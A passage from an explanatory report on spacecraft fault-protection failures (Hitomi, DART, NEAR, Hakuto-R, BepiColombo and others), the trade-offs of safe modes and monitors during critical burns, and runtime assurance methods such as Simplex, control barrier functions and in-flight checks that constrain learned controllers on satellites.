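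Giving each lane its own monitor and command line would have limited a single short to one lane. But damp air in one compartment could still corrode all three connectors, so the lines would also have needed physical separation, or at least better protection from water.

Oberg describes repairs but mentions no redesign of the shared line. In August the crew replaced the old boxes, made a thermal barrier out of a surplus reference book and tape, and removed the jumper cables. While the cables were in place, the computers had no protection from real surges, but none came. For the repair, the shuttle took over control of the station's attitude. It was a useful backup because it had its own computers and thrusters. Oberg argues that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal.

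His article is a journalist's account of an internal document, so it is weaker evidence than a published inquiry. But the physical evidence supports it, because the crew found the corrosion and bypassing the line brought the computers back.

### Hitomi: a Sun check without a Sun sensor

Japan's X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi, which weighed 2.7 tonnes, went into orbit on 17 February 2016 and broke apart on 26 March. It determined its attitude with gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars. Gyroscopes give fast readings with a small offset, or bias, which adds up over time. The software used the star tracker to estimate the bias and then subtracted it:

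estimated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

If the satellite is still and the software wrongly estimates the bias at 21.7 degrees per hour, the software calculates that the satellite is rotating at about that rate in the opposite direction. The controller then uses the reaction wheels to bring the calculated rotation to zero, which makes the satellite itself rotate at about 21.7 degrees per hour.

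The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs what happened to Hitomi as follows. Times are in Japan Standard Time.

| Time on 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01–03:22 | Hitomi makes a planned turn towards a new target. |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker resumes work after Earth has blocked its view. The bias estimate jumps, as it normally does for a short time after a restart. The tracker then drops out, and the estimate stays at 21.7 degrees per hour. |
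| About 04:14 | The tracker is working again, but the software rejects its readings. |
| 05:49–06:02 | A ground station receives signs of low power and unusual temperatures. |
| 09:52–10:04 | In the last pass with telemetry, the Sun is about 123 degrees from where it should be. The wheels hold 112 newton metre seconds of angular momentum, close to their limit of 120. |
| 10:06–10:10 (estimate) | The wheels reach their limit, and the software switches to a safe mode that uses thrusters. |
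| About 10:37 (estimate) | The satellite breaks apart. |

The software rejected the star tracker's readings because of a rule meant to filter out occasional bad ones. If a reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree, the software kept its estimate. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error passes one degree in less than three minutes. According to JAXA's reconstruction, the tracker was available again after about four minutes, and from then on the software discarded the correct attitude every time. Hitomi carried a second star tracker, but the team had not finished adjusting the trackers' settings and was using only one that day.

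One of Hitomi's monitors was supposed to detect when the satellite turned away from the Sun. The satellite had Sun sensors, but the monitor used the attitude that the software had calculated, which still looked acceptable.

The designers did not make the monitor rely on the Sun sensor because the sensor gave precise readings only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could take the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun. Relying on it might have triggered safe mode unnecessarily and interrupted good observations. The project also decided against automatic alarms for when the software kept rejecting a star tracker's readings or when the Sun left the sensor's full 41-degree field of view. Operators were supposed to watch for these problems instead, but the project did not communicate the procedures well enough, and nobody intervened after the abnormal telemetry arrived.

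Even the crude 41-degree limit would have helped, because a satellite that started out facing the Sun would have crossed it in just under two hours, about four hours before the wheels reached their limit. JAXA suggests a wider sensor with a limit of 30 degrees. In its example, the alarm triggers a safe mode that switches to the spare control processor, resets the bias estimate and keeps using the wheels, so the satellite never needs its thrusters.

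The limit on the wheels' momentum did not rely on the attitude estimate, but it tripped about six hours after the trouble began, and the safe mode it triggered used the wrong thruster settings. This mode was designed to be well separated from normal control. It switched to spare gyroscopes, Sun sensors, thrusters and a spare processor, and looked for the Sun directly. But operators had sent the satellite the wrong settings on 28 February, after it extended a long boom that changed its mass distribution.

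An employee of a support company had calculated the settings with one software tool and typed them into another, which required negative numbers to be entered as positive ones. The employee did not know this, the tools had no manual, and nobody ran the simulation that would have revealed the mistake. When the software commanded torque in a negative direction, the thrusters pushed in the positive direction. Attempts to slow the satellite made it spin faster, which probably broke both solar panels off at the base.

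The error in the thruster settings was unrelated to the star tracker. For 27 days it was a latent fault, meaning it had not yet caused a failure. The common design assumption that faults come one at a time gives little protection here, because a latent fault can begin well before a second fault and still be present when the second one triggers the backup. A better Sun monitor could have saved Hitomi that morning, but the wrong settings would still have been on board in the next emergency.

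JAXA recommended that software not reject a star tracker for long periods, and that the monitor use measurements such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels when star-tracker data are unusable. It also recommended that operators use thruster settings that engineers verified before launch or, failing that, test new ones on a simulator before sending them.

The evidence is stronger for the slow rotation than for the breakup. Telemetry shows the false bias estimate and the rejected star tracker, but the thrusters fired after the last telemetry arrived. JAXA reconstructed that phase by simulating the satellite with the faulty settings, and the simulated satellite spun fast enough to break off the panels.

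### When the estimate and the measurement disagree

DART and Hitomi had opposite rules for handling a disagreement between an estimate and a sensor. DART's software discarded its estimate and accepted a faulty velocity reading, while Hitomi's kept a faulty estimate and discarded a correct attitude reading. Each rule suited some faults and made others worse. Comparing only two sources can show that one is wrong, but not which. A third source can show which one is wrong if it does not share the error.

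A monitor that reads only the controller's estimate of attitude or position cannot detect an error in that estimate. A controller that works well brings the estimate to its target even when the estimate is wrong, so the monitor detects no fault. The monitor can still detect a weak wheel or a stuck thruster, because these leave the estimate away from its target.

An independent check can sometimes use hardware the satellite already has. If a satellite's solar panels produce little power in daylight, it is probably not facing the Sun, even if its software calculates that it is. This check is crude, since a damaged panel would also trigger it, and it doesn't work in Earth's shadow. But it would have given Hitomi a warning that did not depend on the attitude estimate. JAXA reported that it was developing a way to find the Sun from solar panel power for a later satellite, the Super Low Altitude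 Test Satellite.

On both Ariane 5 and the space station, one fault shut down every redundant unit, through a shared program on the rocket and a shared wire on the station. Better measurements would not have been enough to prevent these failures. The remedy is to ensure that no single error or signal can switch off the last working unit.

### What inquiries leave out

These cases show that a second unit or a separate monitoring function is not enough to make protection independent. They do not show how often protection fails. Suppose a group of spacecraft has 100 serious faults, and the monitors catch 97. The other three lead to losses, and the inquiry into each loss finds that the protection failed. Someone who read only those reports would see monitors fail in every case, although they missed only 3 percent of the faults.

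Faults that engineers catch are recorded in much less detail. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that in a programme of Ariane 5's size, reviews deal successfully with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures, but it had no reason to describe them. A monitor that restarts a sensor in flight may likewise leave only a few lines of telemetry. Losses that destroy the evidence can distort the record in the other direction, because investigators may never learn whether a monitor shared the fault.

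The reports also do not show how much of each loss was due to the shared component. Under NASA's definition, removing any one of an accident's immediate causes would have prevented it, so a better GPS receiver, a different gain, a larger sphere or an independent rangefinder might each have prevented DART's collision. Scott Croomes, who chaired the board, told reporters that there was "not one single cause", according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*.

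The recommended remedies are also less certain than the causes. Investigators can replay a failure with an extra sensor and find that it would have helped, but they can't learn from the replay how often the sensor would have raised false alarms on other days. Hitomi's designers left the Sun sensor out of the monitor because they worried about such false alarms.

The public record is also incomplete. NASA withheld the full DART report because of export-control rules and issued an overview instead, although NASA Watch later found a much longer version online. To estimate how often monitors share the faults they should catch, researchers would need comparable records of the faults monitors did catch, but operators rarely publish a full inquiry into a spacecraft that recovered.

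## How often do spacecraft monitors raise false alarms or do the damage themselves?

Lists of safe-mode entries are the closest thing to a record of spacecraft that recovered, since each entry means a monitor tripped, and the craft usually survived to report it. In 2018 Travis Imken of JPL and colleagues gathered 240 such entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, about 11 each on average. The collection starts with the Jupiter probe Galileo, launched in 1989. It combines records from JPL, two other NASA centres and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019).

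### A safe mode every seven months

An interplanetary spacecraft has about a 60 percent chance of entering safe mode within 200 days, according to Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post that draws on Imken's work. At a constant daily risk, that would be one entry every 218 days on average, or about five in three years.

Imken's team wanted these numbers for planning missions with electric engines, which push so weakly that they must run for weeks or months at a time. A craft in safe mode is not thrusting, so it loses time whether or not the alarm was justified. The lost time includes the wait for the next ground contact, the investigation and the time recovery commands take to reach the craft. Pujari and colleagues simulate many versions of a planned mission and calculate how much thrusting time safe modes would take in all but the worst few percent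 of them. Planners can then allow for that loss, including the part caused by false alarms, in the schedule and fuel supply before launch.

The rate depends on some strong assumptions. Pujari and colleagues treat all the entries as draws from one population, although the spacecraft range from small probes to large ones and the Moon, Saturn and the Kuiper Belt are each represented by a single mission. They assume that no safe mode sets off another, which they concede may not be realistic. This matters here because a chain of safe modes is one way protection can itself become the problem. They also treat no interval as censored, that is, cut off before the next event. If a craft has gone three years without a safe mode when the study ends, those years should lower the estimated rate. Leaving them out makes safe modes look more frequent than they are.

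The data cannot show how many of the 240 entries were responses to a real danger, because the collection sorts causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown, with no class for false alarms. A "hardware" entry might come from a wheel that seized or a sensor that gave a few bad readings, and a "software" entry from a controller that miscalculated or a monitor whose limit was too tight.

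Even with better records, counting the missions that safe mode saved would require judgement, because a real fault does not always endanger the spacecraft. In November 2026 NASA's Mars rover Perseverance went into safe mode after both of its ultra-high-frequency radios malfunctioned, as Rabie (2026) reports in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*. The rover uses these radios to send large amounts of data through orbiters. It could still talk to Earth directly, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026). So the alarm was correct, but the rover might well have survived without safe mode. Someone would have to estimate, for each entry into safe mode, what would have happened otherwise.

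### What goes wrong in flight software

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and, in hindsight, could have been written to produce a better outcome. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, spent two years collecting them with two assessment teams. Thirty-one occurred in spacecraft, eight in launch vehicles, eight in aircraft, two in missiles, and six in medical or commercial systems. Half of the incidents ended with a vehicle or mission lost or a mission cut short.

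The teams classified each incident by whether the software had stopped producing output or had produced wrong output. The output was wrong in 47 cases (85 percent) and stopped in eight. A watchdog timer could have detected only those eight. The share is even lower among the 39 spacecraft and launch vehicles in Prokop's table, where the software stopped producing output in only three.

Resets did little better. The teams judged that a reboot would have cleared four of the 55 problems, including three of the eight silent failures and one of the 47 with wrong output. The wrong-output case was a Patriot missile battery whose clock error grew the longer it ran. Rebooting clears errors in the computer's temporary state, but it doesn't fix mistakes in a program's logic.

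Resets were part of the failure in two of the three silent cases in space. The Mars rover Spirit restarted repeatedly in 2004 because its memory was full, and lost contact for a time. Israel's lunar lander Beresheet crashed in 2019 after reboots during its descent shut down the engine. A restart that would be harmless in cruise interrupts the continuous thrust a lander needs during descent.

Prokop also found that adding code could have averted 40 percent of the incidents, for instance by handling a situation missing from the requirements. She considers 16 percent "unknown-unknowns", which a project could not reasonably have foreseen, and sees this as a reason to have backups that can handle software errors. It is also a reason to prefer monitors that check outcomes, like InnoCube's limit on rotation.

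Like the inquiries, the survey covers only known failures, so its figures give no failure rate. Prokop acknowledges that several of the labels are subjective, and she leaves for later work the questions of which missions had a monitor or backup and whether one would have helped. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the NEAR spacecraft, whose fault protection aborted a critical burn in 1998.

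### Protection that did the damage

The most direct recent case is Otter 24C, a spacecraft that the American company Starfish Space built to inspect dead satellites for NASA. It launched on 1 October 2026 (Friesen 2026, *NASA's SSPICY Mission to Demonstrate In-Space Inspection Technologies*). Operators lost contact while they were still testing and calibrating its systems. Investigators found that an error in the fault protection had kept the radio switched off, according to a Taiwanese news report (林 2026, *美國太空總署檢視退役衛星任務受挫 太空船失聯凸顯軌道挑戰*). The company announced the problem on 3 November, and the $15 million mission was over (Boyle 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*).

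Public accounts do not describe the error or explain why the radio turned off. Operators can usually correct flight software from the ground, but this mistake in fault protection cut off the radio link they needed to do so. On a spacecraft arranged like Solar Orbiter, operators can still have a chance to act after every level of protection fails, provided the radio works. A function that can turn off the radio can therefore defeat all the levels above it. JPL's rule that such a step needs two independent detections addresses a false reading, but it gives little protection if the mistake is in the logic that acts on the detections. A separate timer that turns the receiver back on regardless of what the rest of the software decides would cover more of these mistakes.

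The loss of Mars Global Surveyor shows how a protective response can do harm while working as designed. In November 2006, after ten years in space, the orbiter had a problem with a solar panel and turned to an emergency orientation. Prokop traces the loss to an erroneous command. NASA's investigation found that the emergency orientation exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The power software treated the battery's heat as a sign of overcharging and reduced the charging current, and both batteries ran down. The designers had not included a check that the orientation was thermally safe. Each step was reasonable for the fault it was meant to treat, but together they disabled the orbiter.

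NASA's NEAR probe was supposed to match speed with the asteroid Eros in a series of burns. The main engine ignited for the largest burn on 20 December 1998 but shut down almost at once because the on-board system had measured a sideways acceleration above its limit. The engine was working properly. The review board concluded that a normal start-up jolt had exceeded a limit that engineers had set too low. A longer persistence count, which requires more consecutive readings above the limit before the system acts, might have prevented the shutdown.

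The false alarm alone would only have made NEAR miss a burn. The greater danger came afterward, because the command sequence for an aborted burn lacked one command, and the craft began to tumble. It fired its thrusters thousands of times, used about 29 kilograms of fuel and took 27 hours to recover enough to contact Earth. The investigators could not fully reconstruct those hours. NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December and went into orbit around it in February 2000, about 13 months late.

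An abort sequence runs only when something has already gone wrong, so it is rarely used and its errors go unfixed. Hitomi's faulty thruster settings went unnoticed for the same reason. A monitor's designer therefore has to consider both the probability of a false alarm and how well the response works on a healthy vehicle. Engineers can test the response before flight by triggering it with nothing wrong.

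### A correct reading that looked wrong

On 25 April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 craft on the Moon. The lander measured its height with radar and also estimated it from its own motion. A filter discarded radar readings that differed too much from the estimate, on the assumption that the radar had failed.

On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured height jumped. The filter treated the jump as a fault, and the software then relied on its estimate alone. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It descended slowly under power until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

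The filter was a monitor because it checked a sensor and could remove it from the control loop. Like Hitomi's, which kept rejecting a working star tracker, it rejected a working sensor, but for a different reason. Hitomi's estimate was wrong because of a fault in the calculation, whereas the lander's estimate of its own motion was good but an assumption about the ground was wrong. The company had moved the landing site late in the project, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach, where a check that had been reasonable for the original site was wrong. Prokop therefore classes the loss as one that extra code could have averted and that the project could reasonably have foreseen.

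A more tolerant filter might have saved the lander. After the jump, the radar readings would have kept falling at about the lander's rate of descent, which a broken radar's readings probably would not have done. A rule could readmit a sensor whose readings stay consistent for some time, but it would also readmit a radar with a constant error. Most of the sensor-related incidents in Prokop's survey happened because software acted on input it should have rejected. Software caused eight of the 55 incidents by mishandling sensor input, and the table describes only one of them, Hakuto-R, as a rejection of data. On Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the software mistook a signal for touchdown and shut down the engine too early. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it acted on a faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. Engineers who loosen a plausibility check after a loss like Hakuto-R therefore make accidents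 from bad sensor data, the more common kind, somewhat more likely.

### BepiColombo's short burn

The ESA-JAXA spacecraft BepiColombo reached Mercury on 21 November 2026. At 18:24 UTC, 635 kilometres above the surface and out of contact with Earth as planned, it began a braking burn that should have lasted 37 minutes. The burn ended early, after about 77 percent of the intended change in velocity. When the signal returned, operators found the craft in safe mode. About five and a half hours after the burn began, they confirmed that it was in orbit around Mercury, with a period of 75 hours instead of the intended 58 (Emily B, 2026, *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*).

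ESA has traced the problem to a "software glitch". GeekRadar's *BepiColombo's braking burn fell short. Its new orbit takes 17 hours longer* (2026) places the glitch in the software that points the craft and controls the thrusters. WinFuture's *BepiColombo meldet Probleme* (2026) similarly places it between attitude control and propulsion. ESA and the manufacturer, Airbus, were still investigating on 2 December.

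ESA has not said that a monitor switched off a healthy engine in this case, as one did on NEAR, and the published facts fit several sequences of events. The faulty software may have stopped the thrusters itself, and a monitor may then have put the craft into safe mode because the burn had ended too soon. Or the software may have begun to steer badly, and a monitor may have stopped the burn for a good reason. A false alarm is also possible. WinFuture's summary puts the switch to emergency operation after the engine stopped, which fits the first sequence best, but a news summary is weak evidence for the order of events inside a computer.

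It is much clearer why the mission survived. BepiColombo had approached so slowly that Mercury's gravity would have held it for a while even without the burn. ESA calls this technique "weak stability capture" and says no mission had used it at another planet before. The operators had also planned many smaller burns to lower the orbit, and could adjust them to make up the shortfall without adding any. The trajectory therefore left the craft in a tolerable state after an interruption, which an ordinary orbit insertion does not. NEAR had a similar advantage, because it was closing on Eros slowly enough to try again. Where mission designers can arrange this, interruptions of every kind do less harm, whether or not a monitor causes them. For BepiColombo, it required a journey of eight years and nine planetary flybys.

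The cause still matters for the burns ahead. Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage*, notes that many more are due in the coming months, each planned from the result of the one before.

### What happens without a monitor

Clementine is a good reason to include monitors, despite the cases of Otter, NEAR and Hakuto-R. This American probe had mapped the Moon and was on its way to an asteroid when its software hung on 7 May 1994 with thrusters firing. They fired for 11 minutes, until the fuel for attitude control was gone and the craft was spinning about 80 times a minute, which made the asteroid flyby impossible.

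A watchdog timer, the simplest kind of monitor, could have stopped this. According to later accounts, Clementine's processor had a hardware watchdog, but the team had not had time to write the software to use it. A watchdog with a five-second limit, tied to a reset that also closes the thruster valves, would have kept the fuel loss below one percent of what the thrusters burned in 11 minutes.

Prokop's table, by contrast, lists Clementine as a case of wrong output, which is true of the thrusters, and records that a reboot would not have cleared the problem. If the software had hung, a prompt reboot probably would have. Changing that one label would not alter the general picture, since five recoverable cases out of 55 is still only 9 percent. But the case suggests that the survey is a poor guide to the value of watchdogs in particular, because a reboot can stop harm without fixing its cause,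 and stopping the harm is often all a monitor is meant to do.

CAPSTONE, a small lunar probe funded by NASA, is a recent example of a rescue and a close counterpart to Otter. In July 2022, days after launch, a badly formed command from the ground disabled its radio. A flaw in the flight software kept the fault protection from restarting the radio immediately, as it should have. The craft's autonomous software later cleared the fault and restored contact, but the operators lost about a day and had to postpone a manoeuvre. Prokop counts it as a near loss of the mission. Here too the fault protection contained an error, but another layer could still turn the radio on.

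### Why designers switch monitors off for a burn

Before a critical burn, designers often disable some monitors, widen their limits or raise their persistence counts. Simple arithmetic shows why they do this even though it reduces protection when the craft is in most danger.

Suppose an alarm sounds, and the probability that it is genuine is *p*. Stopping for a false alarm costs *F*. Ignoring a genuine one costs *M*, over and above what the fault would cost if the craft stopped. Stopping is the better choice when

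*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

During quiet cruise, the loss from a needless safe mode (*F*) may be a few days, while the loss from ignoring a real fault (*M*) may be the spacecraft. If *M* is a thousand times *F*, stopping makes sense whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds about 0.1 percent. During an ordinary orbit insertion, stopping the burn may send the craft past the planet for good. *F* is then about as large as *M*, so stopping makes sense only if the alarm is more likely genuine than false. If the fault would ruin the mission whether or not the burn stopped, *M* is close to zero, and the monitor should not stop the burn.

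An alarm during a burn is also less likely to be genuine than the monitor's designers might hope. If a burn has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real fault that the monitor would detect, and a 1 in 200 chance of a harmless jolt that would trip it, as on NEAR, then only one alarm in six would be genuine. Those odds easily justify stopping during cruise, but they are a weak case for stopping halfway through a burn to enter orbit.

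The average rate of safe modes doesn't help set these numbers. One entry every 218 days would put the chance of a safe mode during any given 37 minutes at about 1 in 8,500, but that average doesn't apply to a burn, when engines start, propellant moves and software that has been idle for months runs. Engineers also can't get the true figure from two burns that became known because they went wrong. They have to get it from ground tests and from earlier, less important burns with the same engine.

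Designers can change the response to an alarm instead of disabling it. The software can switch to a spare unit and continue the burn, or restart the engine after an interruption, so that a false alarm causes a delay of only seconds. This keeps some protection against real faults. It also requires more complex logic that runs only in emergencies, and mistakes in that logic can go unnoticed, as NEAR's missing command did.

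Switching monitors off lets some faults go undetected, and it also requires someone to decide in advance which protection each phase needs. That decision can be wrong. In June 2015 a Falcon 9 rocket broke up during launch with a Dragon cargo capsule on top. The capsule separated from the rocket and might have landed under its parachutes, but its software did not allow them to open in that phase of the flight, and it was destroyed when it hit the sea. SpaceX gave later capsules the ability to open their parachutes during launch.

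## How can fixed rules keep a learned controller safe?

Many spacecraft monitors act only after something measurable has gone wrong, such as the spacecraft spinning too fast. Runtime assurance, the most similar method in work on learned controllers, can act earlier by checking a controller's commands and altering or replacing unsafe ones before they reach the motors or thrusters.

A rescue in May 2016 shows the method at work, with a human in place of the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected an imminent crash,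 rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could act without determining why the pilot had stopped flying, and it would treat a neural network the same way, as a source of commands that may or may not be safe.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

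Sorting a list illustrates the principle. Suppose a fast new sorting program may contain errors. A short check can show whether its output is complete and in order. If it isn't, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead, so the final list is always right, whatever the fast program does.

Control is harder, because a bad command has already moved the vehicle by the time anyone can measure its effect. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car heading at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls it a common error to confuse the states that are acceptable now with the smaller set from which the backup can recover. A monitor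 that waits until the vehicle reaches the edge of the larger set will switch too late.

Take a small craft that approaches a space station at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.5² / (2 × 0.01) = 12.5 metres

If one second passes between the measurement and the braking, the craft travels another 0.5 metres. Under the rule, the backup therefore takes control and brakes as hard as it can when the distance falls to 13 metres. This distance depends on speed, and at 0.6 metres per second it would be 18.6 metres, so the software must keep recalculating it.

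This calculation assumes that the craft coasts during the delay. If a faulty controller accelerated it at 0.01 metres per second squared for that second, the craft would need about 13.5 metres to stop. Engineers have to allow for the worst command the controller could give before the switch takes effect, but they can do so with a few lines of algebra and without examining the neural network.

### Changing a command as little as possible

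A switch discards the learned controller's command. A filter instead looks for the safe command closest to it. Many filters use a control barrier function, *B*, which gives every state of the vehicle a number. As Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) define it in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, *B* is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every state where the vehicle may start. The filter accepts a command only if

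rate of change of *B* + α(*B*) ≥ 0

where α(*B*) is zero when *B* is zero and grows as *B* grows. Far from danger, *B* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If every command meets this condition, a vehicle that starts with *B* at zero or above stays there.

For the approaching craft, *B* can be the distance to the station minus the stopping distance, and α(*B*) can be one tenth of *B* per second. The one-second delay is left out here to keep the numbers simple. At 0.5 metres per second, the filter does the following:

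| Distance to station | *B* | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 m | 5 m | None |
| 15 m | 2.5 m | Half of the maximum |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | The maximum |

The filter intervenes earlier than the switch, but more gently. It can also enforce several limits at once, whereas a switch usually handles one or a few, as Hobbs and colleagues note in their framework for testing spacecraft autonomy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and tight deadlines, because filters can chatter (the command jumps rapidly back and forth) and have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

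Engineers sometimes can't use a filter because they don't have access to the command it would need to change. The network that Hobbs and colleagues flew chose only the direction their satellite should point, and other software turned that choice into wheel commands. A guardrail on the network's output can change the requested direction or switch to a backup, but it can't limit the torque directly.

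### A correct rule with a wrong distance

Suppose the craft's range sensor reads 5 metres too long. The backup takes over at a reading of 13 metres, when the craft is really 8 metres away, and starts braking when it is really 7.5 metres away. The craft hits the station at about 0.32 metres per second, nearly two thirds of its original speed, even though the rule and the code that applies it are both correct.

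If the sensor reads 5 metres too short, the craft stops 5 metres early, which is a false alarm. Designers can protect against both errors by adding a margin of 5 metres, so that the rule intervenes at a reading of 18 metres. But then the craft can never come within a measured 5 metres of the station, however slowly it moves, so it would have to switch the rule off for the last stretch in order to dock. A margin also helps only if designers know how large the error can get. When DART collided, its collision alarm and guidance system shared navigation data that were wrong by 130 metres.

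An error in the model of the vehicle does similar harm. If the thrusters are 20 percent weaker than expected, the craft needs 15.6 metres to stop, and a rule that intervenes at 13 metres acts too late even with a perfect sensor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. They recommend planning for a range of possible behaviour. Here that would mean using the weakest plausible braking in the formula, which would make the craft stop earlier than necessary on most days.

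### What has flown

InnoCube's Safety Cage is one of the few sets of fixed rules that have constrained a neural network in flight. It limited rotation and torque, and it capped wheel speed at 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the long axis. The software clipped wheel commands to stay within these caps, acting as a very simple filter. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes, for safety and to save power.

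On 17 December 2025 the network made the same large turn six times after an initial manoeuvre, and settled within one degree on all three axes every time. Settling took 44 to 96 seconds, longer than the 14 to 38 seconds predicted in simulation. Two days earlier, the network had settled after all six manoeuvres in a more varied set. The satellite's original controller met the one-degree standard in only three of seven manoeuvres in one set and two of six in another. The comparison favours the network, because engineers had tuned the original controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of 17 degrees at best. The error measurements also come from the gyroscope that the network itself used, so they would not reveal drift in that sensor.

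Djebko and colleagues describe 16 manoeuvres by the network and report that the Safety Cage did not intervene in any experiment. Even if the manoeuvres were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true intervention rate of about one in six. The flights are therefore good evidence that the network can turn the satellite, but very weak evidence that the cage would stop it in time. Operators can change the limits by radio, so they could easily test the cage by lowering the spin limit until an ordinary turn trips it.

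Because the cage shares a program and a processor with the network, a bug that froze the processor would probably stop both. *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014), a guide for engineers who build safety-critical computers, treats a separate chip for the monitor as accepted practice. It also requires that the monitor be able to act without cooperation from the program it watches. InnoCube's arrangement saves hardware, which is reasonable on a satellite that can survive tumbling, but it is a poor model for satellites that would be lost if they tumbled.

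On the satellite that Hobbs and colleagues flew, the network had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too close, the network turned the sensor away from the target and kept the required distance. The flight was a useful test of the network, but it provides little evidence about the guardrails because the team left the analysis of their performance for a later paper. The F-16 rescue is better evidence that an intervention can work, although it involved one well-understood hazard and doesn't provide a failure rate.

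### Checking a learned certificate during flight

An engineer can write down a barrier function for a craft moving along a line, but it is much harder to find a good one for a satellite that has to approach another through a narrow corridor in three dimensions. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to act as *B*, usually together with the controller. This network, called a neural certificate, proves that the controller is safe only if it meets the barrier conditions everywhere.

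Checking it everywhere is expensive, but a single flight passes through only a tiny fraction of the possible states. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during the flight, and only in places the satellite could soon reach. Every tenth of a second, their monitor does the following:

1. It calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given the limits of its thrusters.
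2. If none of these states is unsafe, it lets the flight continue.
3. If some are, it checks the barrier conditions along the part of the certificate's edge, where *B* is zero, that the satellite could reach.
4. If any condition fails there, it raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response.

The monitor does not need access to the controller, only to the range of commands the controller can give.

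Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in a simulated rendezvous with 323 random starting points. For comparison, they ran an existing tool that checks a certificate everywhere in advance. It verified two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds and found an error in the largest within about six seconds, but it had not finished checking a fourth after two hours. The runtime monitor found violations of that certificate in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. It raised no warnings for the two verified certificates.

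The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 available. But an average does not show that every step met the deadline, and Henzinger and colleagues expect the monitor to have more work near the edge of the certified region, where a delay matters most. They also warn that the fail-safe may react too late there. The rise from 5 to 164 also has a drawback, because a longer look ahead includes more states that the satellite would never visit. A warning therefore shows that the proof has a gap nearby, not that a collision is coming.

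With this method, engineers don't have to trust a learned certificate as much, but they still have to trust the model of the satellite's motion and the measurement of its current position.

### Formal rules for a satellite's commands

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a gate for every command an AI gives on a small satellite. Each command must pass six checks. For example, it must leave at least 0.5 watts of spare power, the battery must be above 20 percent, and the collision risk must stay below one in 10,000. Seven more rules cover behaviour over time and are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One requires the satellite to stay in safe mode until the system has confirmed its recovery.

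In the worked example, a satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow. Its solar panels produce 4.20 watts and its basic functions use 3.70. The AI requests to run a wildfire detector that needs another 0.52 watts, which would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short. The gate flags the request and postpones it by six minutes.

The refusal is sensible, but the postponement would not solve the power problem. Barma and colleagues place the new time after the eclipse, but an eclipse in such an orbit lasts about half an hour, so six minutes later the satellite would be in shadow, with no solar power. The power rule would reject the detector again if the gate checks its own alternatives as strictly as the AI's requests.

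So far the proposal consists of analysis and simulation. Its rules take their values from a "digital twin", a simulation of the satellite that runs on board. If the twin overestimates the power from a damaged panel, the gate may approve a command it should refuse. Hitomi's Sun monitor had the same weakness because it relied on a calculated attitude.

### Dangers that do not fit in a rule

Runtime assurance works only if someone can express the danger as a limit on something measurable. This was easy to do for fast rotation on InnoCube, but the Safety Cage would not intervene if the network turned the satellite smoothly to the wrong target.

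Even a simple driving rule can need a complicated measurement. "Keep two metres away from pedestrians" is easy to write down, but software has to recognise the pedestrians first. That software is usually a neural network, so the fixed rule then depends on a learned component.

Hobbs and colleagues reply that a monitor can simulate the next stretch of motion and check whether the vehicle stays within its limits, so it doesn't need a formula for every safe state. This helps when the safe states are hard to calculate, but only if someone can state the limits clearly.

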